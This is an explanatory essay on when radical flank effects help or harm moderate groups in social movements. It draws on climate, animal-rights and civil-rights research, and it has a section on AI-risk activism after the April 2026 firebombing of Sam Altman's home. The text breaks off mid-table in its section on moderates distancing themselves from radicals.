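# Conditions that make radical flank effects positive or negative

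## What radical flank effects are and why their direction varies

A radical flank effect occurs when the radicals in a social movement help or harm its moderates. When climate activists glue themselves to a motorway, for example, the public, donors or ministers may change how they treat an environmental charity that had no part in the action. Social scientists call the effect positive if the charity gains and negative if it loses. Researchers have reported both, sometimes for the same pair of groups, and have proposed various conditions that might determine which occurs.

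### The term and its history

In her 1975 book on the American women's movement, the political scientist Jo Freeman used the term "radical flank" for the more revolutionary women's groups, beside which other feminists could look respectable. According to *Harmony in Discord* (Rooney, 2024), a thesis on the US civil rights movement, the sociologist Herbert Haines coined the phrase "radical flank effect" in 1984. Haines had tracked the funding of Black organizations over time, and he took rising outside income for the moderate ones as a sign that radicals were helping them. His 1988 book, *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream*, also considered legislation, and it challenged the popular view that Black radicals had done the movement more harm than good. His central claim, according to *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990), was that the emergence of radical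 alternatives led white Americans to support the moderates.

Haines's mature definition, in his 2013 encyclopedia entry *Radical Flank Effects*, describes a process among radicals, moderates and third parties outside the movement. These outsiders determine who counts as radical by how legitimate they find a group's objectives, rhetoric and tactics, so the label is relative. Morgan notes that the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), one of the moderate groups in Haines's study, had once been considered radical. An organization can also look radical to one audience and moderate to another at the same time, so a finding about "radicals" holds only for the audience whose judgment the researcher used.

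A group can be radical in its tactics, such as blockades or sabotage, or in its goals, such as abolishing an industry that others want to regulate. It can also be radical in only one of these ways, for example by breaking windows to win a small reform or by petitioning for a revolution. Freeman (1975) described feminist groups labeled "reformist" whose platforms would have changed society beyond recognition, and groups labeled "radical" that mostly did educational work.

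Whether a radical flank effect is judged positive or negative can depend on the comparison used. A moderate group's support may rise after a radical protest because it was rising anyway. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a baseline. It examines German news coverage of two climate groups. Last Generation mainly staged unannounced road blockades and acts of vandalism, while Fridays for Future mostly held authorized demonstrations. The paper counts a radical flank effect only where coverage of Last Generation predicts a different change in attitudes to Fridays for Future than coverage of Fridays for Future itself does. In reader comments at left-leaning outlets, support for Fridays for Future rose as coverage of Last Generation accumulated. The paper still classes this as a negative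 effect because coverage of Fridays for Future was associated with more favorable attitudes than coverage of Last Generation was. A researcher who used a scenario without any Last Generation protests as the baseline might have called the same rise positive.

### Contrast, association and the outcomes that researchers measure

Most explanations of the effect rest on two opposing processes, contrast and association. Contrast makes moderates look more reasonable next to radicals. For example, a charity's request for a carbon tax may seem mild to someone who has just read about a blocked motorway. Association leads people to blame the whole movement, moderates included, for what radicals do. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested which process is stronger in two online experiments with 2,772 participants,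 one on animal rights and one on climate. They found that a radical flank increased support for the moderate faction.

That result favors contrast but does not rule out association, because the same person can experience both and a survey measures only their net effect. That effect should shift toward contrast when the groups are easy to tell apart and toward association when they are hard to distinguish.

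Moderates can also gain even if no one thinks better of them. *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of university lecture slides on social movements, includes in its summary of Haines the idea that radical disruption may create a threat that works in the moderates' favor. An official may then settle with the moderates to stop the disruption.

Researchers mainly measure four outcomes: public opinion of the moderate group, public opinion of the cause or the policies it favors, money, and policy change. These can move in different directions after the same protest. In the six experiments of *The activist's dilemma* (2020), participants gave less support to movements that used more extreme actions, such as blocking highways or vandalizing property. In five of the six, they also supported the movement's central cause less. These findings are compatible with those of Simpson and colleagues because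 the outcomes differ. *The activist's dilemma* concerns the movement that took the extreme action and its cause, whereas the 2022 experiments concern a moderate faction alongside the radicals. A protest could reduce support for the cause somewhat and still leave the moderates better liked.

*Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* reports a British survey of 1,415 members of the public about Just Stop Oil, a climate group that used disruptive tactics. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with more support for Friends of the Earth, the moderate organization in the study, and stronger identification with it. The researchers asked about support for climate policies separately, which is the only way to find out whether support for a moderate group's goals rises along with support for the group.

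Funding and policy are even less closely tied to public opinion. A few foundations can double a moderate group's income while its public support falls. Morgan explains that Haines counted the civil rights laws of 1964 and 1965 as positive effects because they met old demands of the NAACP and the National Urban League. By that standard, moderates can win even if a poll taken the same month shows irritation with the whole movement.

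### What it means for the direction to depend on a condition

A condition is a circumstance that changes the size or direction of the effect. A short equation makes the idea exact:

support = a + bR + cS + dRS

Here "support" is how much a person supports the moderate group. R is exposure to radicals, which is 1 if the person has heard about the radicals' protest and 0 if not. S is the condition on a scale from 0 to 1, for instance how far the person already favors the movement's goal. The number a is support when R and S are both zero, and c is the difference that S makes when there are no radicals in the picture. The effect of radicals sits in b and d. To isolate it, take support with R = 1 and subtract support with R = 0:

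(a + b + cS + dS) − (a + cS) = b + dS

So b is the effect of radicals on a person with S = 0, and d is how much that effect changes as S goes from 0 to 1. If b and d have opposite signs, the effect changes sign at S = −b/d.

With the invented values a = 50, b = −4, c = 10 and d = 10, and support on a scale from 0 to 100, the effect is −4 + 10S. It changes sign at S = 0.4.

| S (invented scale) | Support without radicals | Support with radicals | Effect of radicals |
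|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 46 | −4 |
| 0.2 | 52 | 50 | −2 |
| 0.4 | 54 | 54 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 57 | 60 | +3 |
| 1 | 60 | 66 | +6 |

With these numbers, a researcher who surveys a town where S averages 0.2 will report that radicals hurt the moderates, and another in a town where it averages 0.7 will report that they help, both correctly. A third researcher, in a town where S averages 0.4, will find no effect, even if half the residents have warmed to the moderates and the other half have cooled. A null result can mean that nobody reacted or that the reactions cancelled out, and the average alone is not enough to determine which.

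Many conditions change the size of the effect without reversing it. If d were 3 and b still −4, the sign would change at S = 1.33, which is beyond the end of the scale. Radicals would then harm moderates in front of every audience, though less in front of a friendly one. A researcher who finds that d differs from zero has shown only that the condition changes the effect's size. To show that it changes the direction, the researcher needs to find a clear negative effect at one end of the scale and a clear positive one at the other.

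The crossing point also shifts with other factors that affect the outcome. Suppose hostile news coverage lowers the effect by another 3 points for everyone. The effect becomes −7 + 10S, which changes sign at S = 0.7. Without that coverage, the radicals would have moved a person at S = 0.5 slightly toward the moderates, but now they move that person away. A rule such as "sympathetic audiences react well" therefore holds only for a given kind of coverage, tactic and moment.

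It is also harder to estimate how an effect depends on a condition than to estimate the average effect. If half of a sample has S = 0 and the other half has S = 1, estimating d means comparing two effects, each estimated from only half the participants. The margin of error for d is twice that for the average effect, so matching its precision takes four times as many people. An experiment large enough to detect a radical flank effect may be far too small to show what the effect depends on.

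The German study seems to show a real change of sign. Mayrhofer and colleagues used a language model to rate the attitudes in 2,376 articles and 225,121 reader comments from four left-leaning and four right-leaning news outlets. Within 30-day windows, more coverage of Last Generation predicted more support for Fridays for Future in comments at the left-leaning outlets and less at the right-leaning ones, in both cases relative to the baseline. Here S is the outlet's political leaning. However, people who comment on news sites are an unusual sample of the public, and the pattern did not hold over longer periods.

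### How good the evidence on conditions is

*Rebels With a Cause*, a 2025 systematic review by M. C. R. Chamberlain and O. J. Madsen in the journal *Human Arenas*, analyzes studies of how radicals affect public support for moderates, both qualitatively and quantitatively. Climate communication researchers at the University of Hamburg summarized the findings in Climate Matters' *Study of the month* in January 2026. Radicals usually either strengthen or weaken moderates. Many of the studies found that moderate demands seemed more reasonable and realistic when radicals were present. Tactics made a large difference. Chamberlain and Madsen conclude that where there is violence, "a negative radical flank effect seems more likely", and the backlash often extends to the moderates. Moderates can gain even if the public dislikes the radicals, provided people can understand the radicals' concerns and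 don't think they have crossed a moral line.

The scarcity of null results in published work may partly reflect journals' tendency to publish clear effects more readily. Mayrhofer and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes null results harder to omit. Of the sixteen comparisons they report, five show a radical flank effect, three of them positive and two negative. The other eleven show no effect, including one that was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

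Much of the theory about these conditions comes from comparing whole movements. In 2002, the political scientist Devashree Gupta set out an influential list, which Rooney reviews. In her account, a radical flank effect occurs only if the movement has split and outsiders recognize the split. Its direction then depends on whether the moderates can and will distance themselves from the radicals, how vulnerable the government or company facing them is, and how much it would lose by making concessions. These claims are plausible but hard to test with historical cases, because few movements are well documented and the many conditions tend to occur together. For example, Robnett, Glasser and Trammell (2015), in *Waves of Contention*, conclude that a radical flank has no positive effect before or at the peak of a wave of protest when state repression is heavy. They also find that radicals who lack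 formal organization seem to provoke repression. If moderates do badly in a movement where both are present, a handful of cases cannot show whether the cause is the repression or the radicals' lack of organization.

The choice of cases is another problem. Critics have accused research on radical flanks of selection bias, and Rooney responds by applying Gupta's list of conditions to the civil rights movement, which Gupta had left out. But Rooney picked that movement because scholars already agreed that the effect there was positive. Finding the conditions in a successful case cannot show that the outcome would have been different without them. The example also shows how easily researchers can lose track of the order of events, since Rooney's radical group, the Black Panther Party, formed in 1966, after Congress had passed both the Civil Rights Act and the Voting Rights Act.

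An experimenter can avoid these difficulties by randomly assigning people to read about a peaceful blockade, a violent attack or no radicals at all. Any difference in support for the moderates then comes from what people read, apart from chance. This works for conditions that an experimenter can write into a news story, such as tactics. Experimenters can't randomly assign prior sympathy, so even in an experiment a difference between sympathizers and opponents may be due to age, education or party. Experiments also measure first reactions, often to a fictional group. Mayrhofer and colleagues observe that studies reporting harm from disruptive climate protest have mostly been laboratory experiments of this kind, while studies of real groups more often report no harm or some benefit. They suggest that early annoyance may fade with repeated exposure. Survey experiments also can't show whether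 foundations donate or legislatures vote differently, so the main evidence on money and policy comes from historical cases.

Activism on AI risk is a newer case than any of these. AI risk here means the risk of catastrophe or human extinction from advanced AI, not concerns about jobs, data centers or privacy. Campaigners include researchers and policy groups who lobby for regulation, and small protest groups such as PauseAI, which keeps to lawful demonstrations, and Stop AI, whose members have blockaded OpenAI's offices. A blockade could make legislators see the lobbyists as reasonable people to deal with, or it could make them see the whole subject as a fringe obsession.

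## Violence, property damage and peaceful disruption

Radical tactics range from peaceful disruption, which interferes with other people but causes no injury or damage, through property damage to violence against people. Chamberlain and Madsen concluded that violence makes harm to moderates more likely, which implies a turning point somewhere on that scale. A researcher could look for it by varying only how far one movement's radicals go and measuring support for the same moderate group each time. One team did nearly this in France and found that the moderates gained no support. The better-known American experiments compared only two levels of tactics and found that the moderates did gain support.

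### Two experiments in which moderates gained

Simpson and colleagues studied the animal rights movement in their first experiment. They recruited 1,116 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and balanced the sample among Republicans, Democrats and independents. Each participant read about two groups, one after the other. The first group wanted either to improve conditions on factory farms and reduce meat eating, or to end the use of animals for food. Its members either held marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic and office entrances, threw blood and entrails over streets and delivery trucks, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers and meat producers. The researchers varied agenda and tactics independently, so there were four versions of this group.

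Everyone then read the same account of the second group, a moderate one that demonstrated outside factory farms and the headquarters of meat producers.

The second experiment, on the climate movement, had 1,656 participants. The first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and home heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within a year. In the version with radical tactics, its activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The moderate group lobbied governments, sponsored petitions and held peaceful demonstrations.

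The table shows how participants rated the moderate group. The last column divides each difference by the standard deviation (how widely individual ratings vary) so that the two experiments can be compared.

| Rating of the moderate group | Experiment and scale | First group used moderate tactics | First group used radical tactics | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Animal rights, 7-point | 5.01 | 5.25 | +0.14 |
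| Support | Climate, 100-point | 69.31 | 73.15 | +0.14 |
| Identification with the group | Animal rights, 7-point | 4.09 | 4.44 | +0.19 |
| Identification with the group | Climate, 100-point | 53.78 | 59.02 | +0.17 |
| Willingness to act for the group | Climate, 100-point | 48.88 | 53.13 | +0.13 |
| How radical its tactics seem | Animal rights, 7-point | 2.28 | 2.15 | −0.12 |
| How radical its tactics seem | Climate, 100-point | 19.14 | 14.94 | −0.21 |

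These gains are small. A randomly chosen participant who read about radical tactics would support the moderate group more strongly than one who read about moderate tactics about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The radical group lost far more support than the moderate group gained. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics cut support for the radical group from 3.94 to 2.99, about four times the moderate group's gain. For an activist who cares equally about both groups, that loss outweighs the gain. The tradeoff is worthwhile only if support for the moderates matters much more, for instance because they are the ones who meet legislators.

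Contrast seems to explain the gain. Participants who had read about radical tactics thought the moderate group's methods were less radical, identified with the group more, and supported it more. The researchers measured these perceptions but did not vary them, so some people may have identified with the group because they already supported it. But *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, also found in two other experiments that identification with activists drives public support. Association with radicals also seems to have reduced support for the moderate group. Participants in the climate experiment who read about radical tactics believed that other people approved more of the moderate group. Once Simpson and colleagues adjusted for that belief, the remaining effect of radical tactics on support was negative.

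A radical agenda, by comparison, did not change support for the moderate group in either experiment, though it raised identification with the group somewhat in the first. Simpson and colleagues suspect that outsiders trust actions more than mission statements, which organizations write to present themselves well. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics raised support for the moderate group by 0.42 points when the radicals' agenda was moderate and by only 0.05 when it was radical. In the climate experiment, the corresponding gains were 5.1 and 2.6 points. Neither difference is statistically reliable, but both suggest that radicals help moderates most when they use extreme methods for a moderate goal.

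The experiments show that a moderate group can benefit even when the radicals beside it destroy property and throw stones at cars. But each radical version combined several tactics, so the experiments can't show whether the entrails or the blocked traffic caused the effect, or where on the scale the effect changes.

### A French experiment in which they did not

*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a preregistered experiment on a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. The experiment used four increasingly extreme actions: a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transportation, and damage to infrastructure. Compared with a control condition, the extreme actions reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies,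 with larger reductions for more extreme actions. Support for a more moderate climate group did not rise.

A small sample is an unlikely explanation. If the researchers divided participants evenly among the four actions and the control, each group had about 1,600 people. The margin of error for comparing two such groups is about 0.07 standard deviations, half the gain in the American experiments, so a gain as large as the American one would probably have shown up.

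One possible reason for the disagreement is that the studies used different baselines. Simpson and colleagues compared a radical first group with a peaceful first group, so every participant read about two organizations. Their result therefore describes what happens when radicals replace one of two moderate groups. The radicals may have made the remaining moderate group more attractive, or that group may have seemed a little redundant to people who had just read about other peaceful marchers. The French researchers instead measured effects against a control condition, which is closer to testing what happens when radicals appear where there were none.

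Timing may also matter. Simpson and colleagues point out that their participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which makes contrast more likely. Someone who reads about a blockade in March and a charity's petition in June may remember only that climate activists are a nuisance. The participants also read neutral descriptions of both groups, whereas real coverage often passes judgment on protesters, as Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma (2026) note in *Do Words Matter?*.

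The vignettes differed in severity too. Stones thrown at employees' cars and calls for violence against farmers are more severe than anything on the French list, and moderates may benefit from contrast only when the comparison is this severe. If so, they would gain only near the point at which violence is supposed to start harming them. That would leave a narrow range of helpful tactics, which no sensible organizer would aim for. The published experiments leave this possibility open because none has tested the full range from march to injury with the same moderate group.

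The French result deserves more weight on the narrower question of how the general public reacts to a single protest, since its sample is larger and representative. The British survey, in which awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with more support for Friends of the Earth, is still useful because people had heard about a real group for months. However, an association in a survey is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment. For tactics that don't injure anyone, a reasonable estimate of the effect on a moderate group is between zero and a small gain.

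### The activist's dilemma

The French losses among the activists themselves fit a pattern that Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff named the activist's dilemma in 2020. Actions that break norms or inconvenience people win the publicity a movement needs but reduce its popular support. Polite protest keeps that support but gets little publicity. In their experiments, support fell for animal rights, anti-Trump and anti-abortion protests largely regardless of participants' prior ideology, even among people whose politics were close to the cause. Activists may misjudge this effect. In *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, an earlier version of the work, self-identified activists believed that extreme tactics would win the public over.

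A positive radical flank effect would resolve the dilemma between attention and popularity, because radicals would attract the attention and lose popularity while moderates gained support. For this to work, the moderates must gain and the cause must not lose too much support. Both conditions held in the American experiments, where radical tactics left participants' views on climate policy and their intentions to eat less meat roughly unchanged. In the French experiment, the moderates did not gain and the cause lost too much support.

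Jarren Nylund, a graduate student at the University of Queensland, and his colleagues found a more favorable split between views of protesters and views of their cause. They showed descriptions of protests to 178 Australian psychology students and then to a politically representative sample of 511 people in Britain, according to Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). The protesters either held placards at a peaceful rally or blockaded a building and spray-painted it. In both studies, participants judged the blockaders more immoral, identified with them less and supported them less. In the British study, however, the blockade made people more concerned about climate change and more inclined to act on it than the rally did.

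Nylund and colleagues also found no sign that the blockade reduced support for the wider climate movement. But with roughly 255 people per tactic, the margin of error is about 0.17 standard deviations, so they could have missed a modest drop. The increase in concern is the firmer result because it was large enough to detect in a sample of that size.

Disruptive protests can make people more worried about climate change but less willing to support the measure the protesters demand. In research described by the University of Copenhagen (2025), Clara Vandeweerdt found that people ranked climate change as a more important issue after they saw coverage of disruptive protests. But people who saw activists block a road to protest against new Danish motorways became more likely to support the motorways. This helps to reconcile Nylund's results with the French ones.

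The effect on a moderate group may depend on whether it makes the same demand as the radicals. If radicals at a blockade demand a carbon tax, a moderate group that has lobbied for one for years could suffer from the backlash against the policy, even if people like the group better. A moderate group that asks for a different climate policy could benefit from the added concern about climate change and avoid much of that backlash. This is a conjecture, because none of the experiments varied whether the two groups' demands matched.

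### Is property damage the dividing line?

Unlike many activists, the public does not seem to treat damage to objects as the line between acceptable and unacceptable protest. In France, the losses in support grew step by step from an office occupation to damaged infrastructure. The University of Pennsylvania's *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests* asked some Americans about activists "damaging pieces of art" and others about activists "pretending to damage" it. Support was the same in both groups. Respondents apparently objected to the stunt itself and cared little whether the art was damaged.

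In German experiments by the sociologist Swen Hutter, both blockades and symbolic attacks on art reduced sympathy for the climate movement, mainly among people on the left. People on the right had little sympathy to begin with, and their attitudes did not change. Ordinary demonstrations raised sympathy compared with no protest. Blockades reduced sympathy even though they damage nothing, which suggests that people were objecting to something other than damage.

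Hendrik Meyer, a communication researcher at the University of Hamburg, told Climate Matters in an interview that Germans treat the car as a "sacred cow", and that a road blockade there may count as the kind of moral transgression that violence is elsewhere. On this view, whether a tactic backfires depends on what its audience values, so a tactic that is safe in one country may backfire in another.

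Explaining backlash by moral violation easily becomes circular, since any backlash can be taken as proof that somebody crossed a moral line. To test the explanation, researchers would have to ask people which actions they consider immoral before showing them the protest. Nylund's results also count against a simple version of it. His participants judged the blockaders more immoral, and this hurt the blockaders, but concern about the climate still rose. Whether a moral violation also hurts moderates may depend on more than its severity, such as whether people think the moderates were involved.

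None of these experiments described a killing or an injury. Researchers have good reasons not to invent murders by real movements, and participants might not believe such accounts. Most of the systematic evidence on violence against people comes from history.

### Armed groups beside nonviolent campaigns

*Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (Chenoweth and Schock, 2015) examines 106 mostly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, each of which aimed to remove a government, end a foreign occupation or secede. Because all the campaigns had radical goals, comparing those with and without an armed group beside them separates the effect of violence from that of ideology. Chenoweth and Schock counted a campaign as a success only if it achieved all its stated aims within a year of its peak and probably would not have achieved them otherwise.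 They counted partial successes as failures.

Of the 48 campaigns with an armed flank, 22 (46 percent) succeeded, compared with 35 of the 58 without one (60 percent). The difference of about 14 percentage points is not statistically significant. The margin of error is about 19 points either way, so the true success rate with an armed flank could be anywhere from about 33 points lower to a few points higher. Chenoweth and Schock describe this as support for the hypothesis of no effect, but it is stronger evidence against a large benefit than against harm.

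The source of the violence seems to matter. Of the 29 campaigns in which an armed wing grew out of the campaign itself and killed at least one opponent, 12 succeeded (41 percent). Of the 19 in which the armed group was a separate organization fighting in the same country, 10 succeeded (53 percent). The success rate for campaigns without violence was 60 percent. The difference between 41 and 60 percent is significant at the 10 percent level, which is weaker than the usual 5 percent standard, and it disappeared when the researchers took other factors into account. Still, the three rates fall in the expected order if association depends on whether people see the violence as the movement's own.

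Violence most likely hurts a campaign's chances by reducing turnout. For a given population, campaigns with an armed flank drew about 50,000 participants at their peak, compared with about 100,000 for those without one, and larger campaigns succeeded much more often. When Chenoweth and Schock added turnout to their model, the estimated reduction in the chance of success from an armed flank shrank from 14.5 percentage points to about 3. Armed violence plausibly keeps ordinary people at home because any protest becomes more dangerous once soldiers expect armed opponents.

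Chenoweth and Schock acknowledge that the causation could also run the other way, since a campaign that fails to draw crowds may lose patience and produce an armed wing. They examined four campaigns in more detail. They found strong negative effects in two failed campaigns, Burma in 1988 and South Africa from 1952 to 1961. In two successful ones, the Philippines from 1983 to 1986 and South Africa from 1983 to 1994, they found both positive and negative effects. The War Prevention Initiative's summary of the work describes effects that largely cancel out. Chenoweth and Schock conclude that large campaigns often succeed "despite" violent flanks "but seldom because of them."

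Tompkins's *A Quantitative Reevaluation of Radical Flank Effects within Nonviolent Campaigns* (2015) used NAVCO 2.0, a later version of the same data, to examine what happens during a campaign. An armed flank that shared the nonviolent campaign's goals made state repression more likely and more severe, and fewer people turned out afterwards. This supports the turnout explanation. But the campaign did not necessarily make less progress overall. The armed group may have put enough pressure on the government to make up for the people who stayed home, or progress may be hard to measure and the effect too small to detect.

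It is unclear how far these results apply to reform movements in democracies, where most moderate groups work. Violence should reduce turnout less there, since a person who signs a charity's petition in Berlin does not risk being shot because someone else committed arson. But the danger should be greater in other respects because, as Chenoweth and Schock point out, violence looks less legitimate where people can vote and sue. The evidence they review on American reform movements is discouraging for radicals. The sociologist William Gamson examined 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945 and found that militant organizations did not make less militant ones with the same interests more likely to succeed. Deana Rohlinger, who studied the anti-abortion movement, found that moderate organizations could benefit from the extreme rhetoric of more rigid groups but had to distance themselves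 once those groups used violence. Omar Wasow linked violent protest in the 1960s to more votes for Republicans.

Haines's finding that moderate civil rights groups received more money as Black activism radicalized seems to contradict this. Chenoweth and Schock reply that he counted funding, which is only a means to political goals, and that a movement can raise money while losing politically. Fear of radicals may lead a foundation to fund a moderate group and also lead voters to choose a candidate who promises order. The reply is partly convincing, but it doesn't account for the civil rights laws that Haines also counted.

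### The April 2026 attacks on Sam Altman's home

Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The federal complaint alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, meant to kill Altman and then tried to set fire to the company's headquarters (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*, 2026). A blog alleged to be his predicted that AI would cause human extinction. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and arson (Axios, *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence*, 2026). At his July 8 court appearance, a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

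Two days after the first attack, a 25-year-old and a 23-year-old allegedly fired at the house from a car. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that it was unclear whether they were targeting Altman. Earlier that month, someone had fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councilman who supported a data center project, and left a note that read "no data centers". Of these three incidents, only the first attack has a reported link to AI risk. Axios saw no clear trend of AI-related violence at the time.

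Existing research does not directly cover attacks like the firebombing. It would not count as an armed flank in Chenoweth and Schock's data, because it killed nobody and was carried out by one man acting alone, but it is far more serious than throwing stones at cars. Chamberlain and Madsen's conclusion about violence is the closest guide, and it suggests harm to moderate groups that work on AI risk.

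Some early reactions seemed to link peaceful critics of AI to the attack. Brooke Jenkins, San Francisco's district attorney, called for the nation to reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI and its future effects, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Researchers who warn of extinction in sober language could feel that her remark covered them too. Fortune (2026) reported that the protest groups PauseAI and Stop AI faced questions after the attack. Altman wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified and asked for less heated rhetoric and tactics on all sides. He encouraged new policy to help people through an economic transition, but did not offer the limits on AI development that many campaigners on extinction risk want, so his response gives little sign that the attack won the moderates among them a concession.

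No pollster appears to have measured a change in opinion after the attacks. Fortune (2026) cited an NBC News poll in which 26 percent of voters viewed AI positively, but NBC conducted it in March, before the attacks. Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults from April 21 to 23, less than two weeks after the firebombing. In it, 28 percent viewed Altman unfavorably and 18 percent favorably, but there is no earlier figure from the same survey for comparison. Another 31 percent said they were not familiar with him. Many Americans had therefore probably paid the attack little attention, which matters because radicals can't affect how people see moderates if those people never hear of the radicals.

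A useful poll would have asked the same people about a named moderate group and about limits on AI development, both before and after April 10. Even then, the attack's effect would have been hard to isolate. In the same week, Anthropic announced Mythos, an AI model it considered too dangerous to release to the public, and that news alone could have raised concern about AI risk.

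## How clearly radicals and moderates are separated

People can hold PauseAI responsible for the firebombing of Altman's home only if they connect the two. Psychologists have proposed an explanation for why clear separation should lead people to contrast moderates with radicals rather than associate them. The evidence for it comes mostly from experiments unrelated to protest.

### How people sort examples

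In *Mental Construal Processes*, Schwarz and Bless (2007) explain such judgments with their inclusion/exclusion model. To judge something, a person forms a mental picture of it and of a standard to compare it with, using whatever comes to mind most easily. A bad example lowers the judgment if the person includes it in the picture of the thing itself. Psychologists call this effect "assimilation", and researchers on protest call it association. If the person leaves the example out, it can lower the standard instead, which makes the thing look better by comparison.

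An experiment by the same two psychologists in Germany produced both results at once. Participants who had thought about a politician involved in a scandal trusted politicians in general less, but trusted every other politician on the researchers' list more. The disgraced politician lowers people's opinion of politicians as a group because he belongs to it, while other individual politicians look more honest compared with him. By the same logic, a blockade should lower people's opinion of "climate activists" and raise their opinion of a climate charity they know by name. The French experiment in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* fits only half the prediction, since support for the movement fell but support for the moderate group did not rise.

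People include an example in a category or exclude it depending on where they draw the category's boundary, and a few words can change where they draw it. In a study that Schwarz and Bless review, researchers asked students in their first month at university to recall a good or bad event from the last two years. Students who recalled a bad event then rated their current lives lower than students who recalled a good one. The pattern reversed when the researchers added "that is, before you came to the university", because the event now belonged to an earlier period. A moderate group that says radicals are not part of its movement is trying to draw a similar boundary.

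Shared labels and cooperation weaken the boundary between two parties. People rated two strangers' attractiveness as more similar if the strangers had the same college major and less similar if they did not. People's views of themselves shifted towards someone they cooperated with and away from someone they competed with. Open cooperation between radicals and moderates might affect how onlookers see them in the same way, although participants in the cooperation experiment judged themselves, not two outside groups.

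The number of other examples a person can think of also matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone's opinion of AI activists is the average of their opinions of the groups that come to mind. If they think of one radical group that they rate at 10 out of 100 and one peaceful group that they rate at 60, the average is 35. With three peaceful groups at 60 it is 47.5, and with none it is 10. Schwarz and Bless report that a scandal did less damage to trust in politicians generally when people also had trustworthy politicians in mind, but that these extra examples also made the contrast smaller. A movement with many well-known moderate groups should therefore lose less through association and gain less through contrast.

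The model's predictions about violence are less clear. An extreme example has little in common with the rest of a category, so people are more likely to leave it out, which favors contrast. If they include it anyway, it lowers their opinion of the category more than a mild example would. A violent attack could therefore help moderates or hurt them badly. If researchers infer from the outcome whether people grouped the attackers with the moderates, the result will always fit the model. A real test has to vary the grouping directly. Bless and a colleague did this by asking people to choose television shows that were either "typically" or "atypically" good. Choosing typical shows improved people's opinion of television, and choosing atypical ones lowered it.

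### What different onlookers are likely to conclude

Someone who knows that PauseAI circulates petitions and that Stop AI blocks doors has no reason to hold a new Stop AI blockade against PauseAI. They are more likely to compare the two groups, which makes PauseAI look milder. They might still think worse of "AI protesters" as a whole.

Someone who knows only Stop AI will judge all AI protest groups largely by its blockade. If a PauseAI volunteer later asks them to sign a petition, they will probably assume that the volunteer blocks doors too, unless the volunteer quickly explains how the groups differ.

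When people know neither group, how clearly they separate the two depends largely on how they first hear of them. Participants in the American experiments by Simpson and colleagues knew neither group at first, but they soon received a separate description of each. A news report that mentions two groups in one sentence gives readers much less information for telling them apart. In another experiment that Schwarz and Bless review, people rated a face as more attractive right after seeing a less attractive one, but as less attractive when the two appeared side by side. If a report mentions only the radicals, its readers will know only the radicals when they eventually meet a moderate.

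### Separate organizations, ideas and reputations

Organizational separation means radical and moderate groups have different members, funding and leaders. Ideological separation means they want different things, or want the same thing for different reasons. Perceived separation is how well outsiders can tell the groups apart, which depends on names, public statements and news coverage. Outsiders' judgments of the groups depend directly on perceived separation, and differences in funding or goals affect those judgments only if outsiders learn of them.

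The evidence on organizational separation comes mainly from history. Chenoweth and Schock compared campaigns' own armed wings with separate armed groups. Their results suggest that separation helps, but the difference could easily be due to chance. No experiment seems to have varied whether radicals and moderates share money, staff or members.

Ideological separation appears to matter less, since radical goals did not change support for the moderate group in the American experiments. This separation can also shrink even when the organizations remain distinct. Faunalytics' *The Rhetorical Dimensions Of Radical Flank Effects* summarizes a thesis by Dillard that compares the Humane Society of the United States with People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), and the Sierra Club with Earth First!. In Dillard's account, the moderates accept the existing relationship between humans and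 animals or the earth, and the radicals want to change it fundamentally. The thesis examines whether moderate groups adopt the radicals' rhetoric over time. If they do, outsiders will eventually hear the same argument from both. The thesis does not test whether the radicals cause the shift, and it covers only two movements.

Fridays for Future and Last Generation are separate German climate groups with a common cause, but their reputations differ sharply. According to research described by Climate Matters, newspapers usually mention Fridays for Future's demands when they cover the group, while coverage of Last Generation focuses on extremism and crime. Fridays for Future has also criticized Last Generation's tactics, Clean Energy Wire reported. However, right-wing populist outlets tend to treat both groups as criminals, so their readers may see far less separation than other Germans do. Despite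 this separation, most of the comparisons by Mayrhofer and colleagues showed no radical flank effect, so a clear distinction between the groups does not guarantee that moderates gain.

### What happens when moderates condemn radicals

The most direct evidence on perceived separation comes from *They're going too far*, a preregistered experiment with a representative sample of 1,407 non-activist adults in Austria. Participants read about two fictional climate groups, KlimaJetzt ("ClimateNow") and KlimaAlarm ("ClimateAlert"). KlimaJetzt used either moderate or radical tactics. KlimaAlarm was always moderate, and it either endorsed KlimaJetzt's actions or distanced itself from them. The table shows average support for KlimaAlarm.

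| KlimaJetzt's tactics | KlimaAlarm endorsed them | KlimaAlarm distanced itself |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3.84 | 3.72 |
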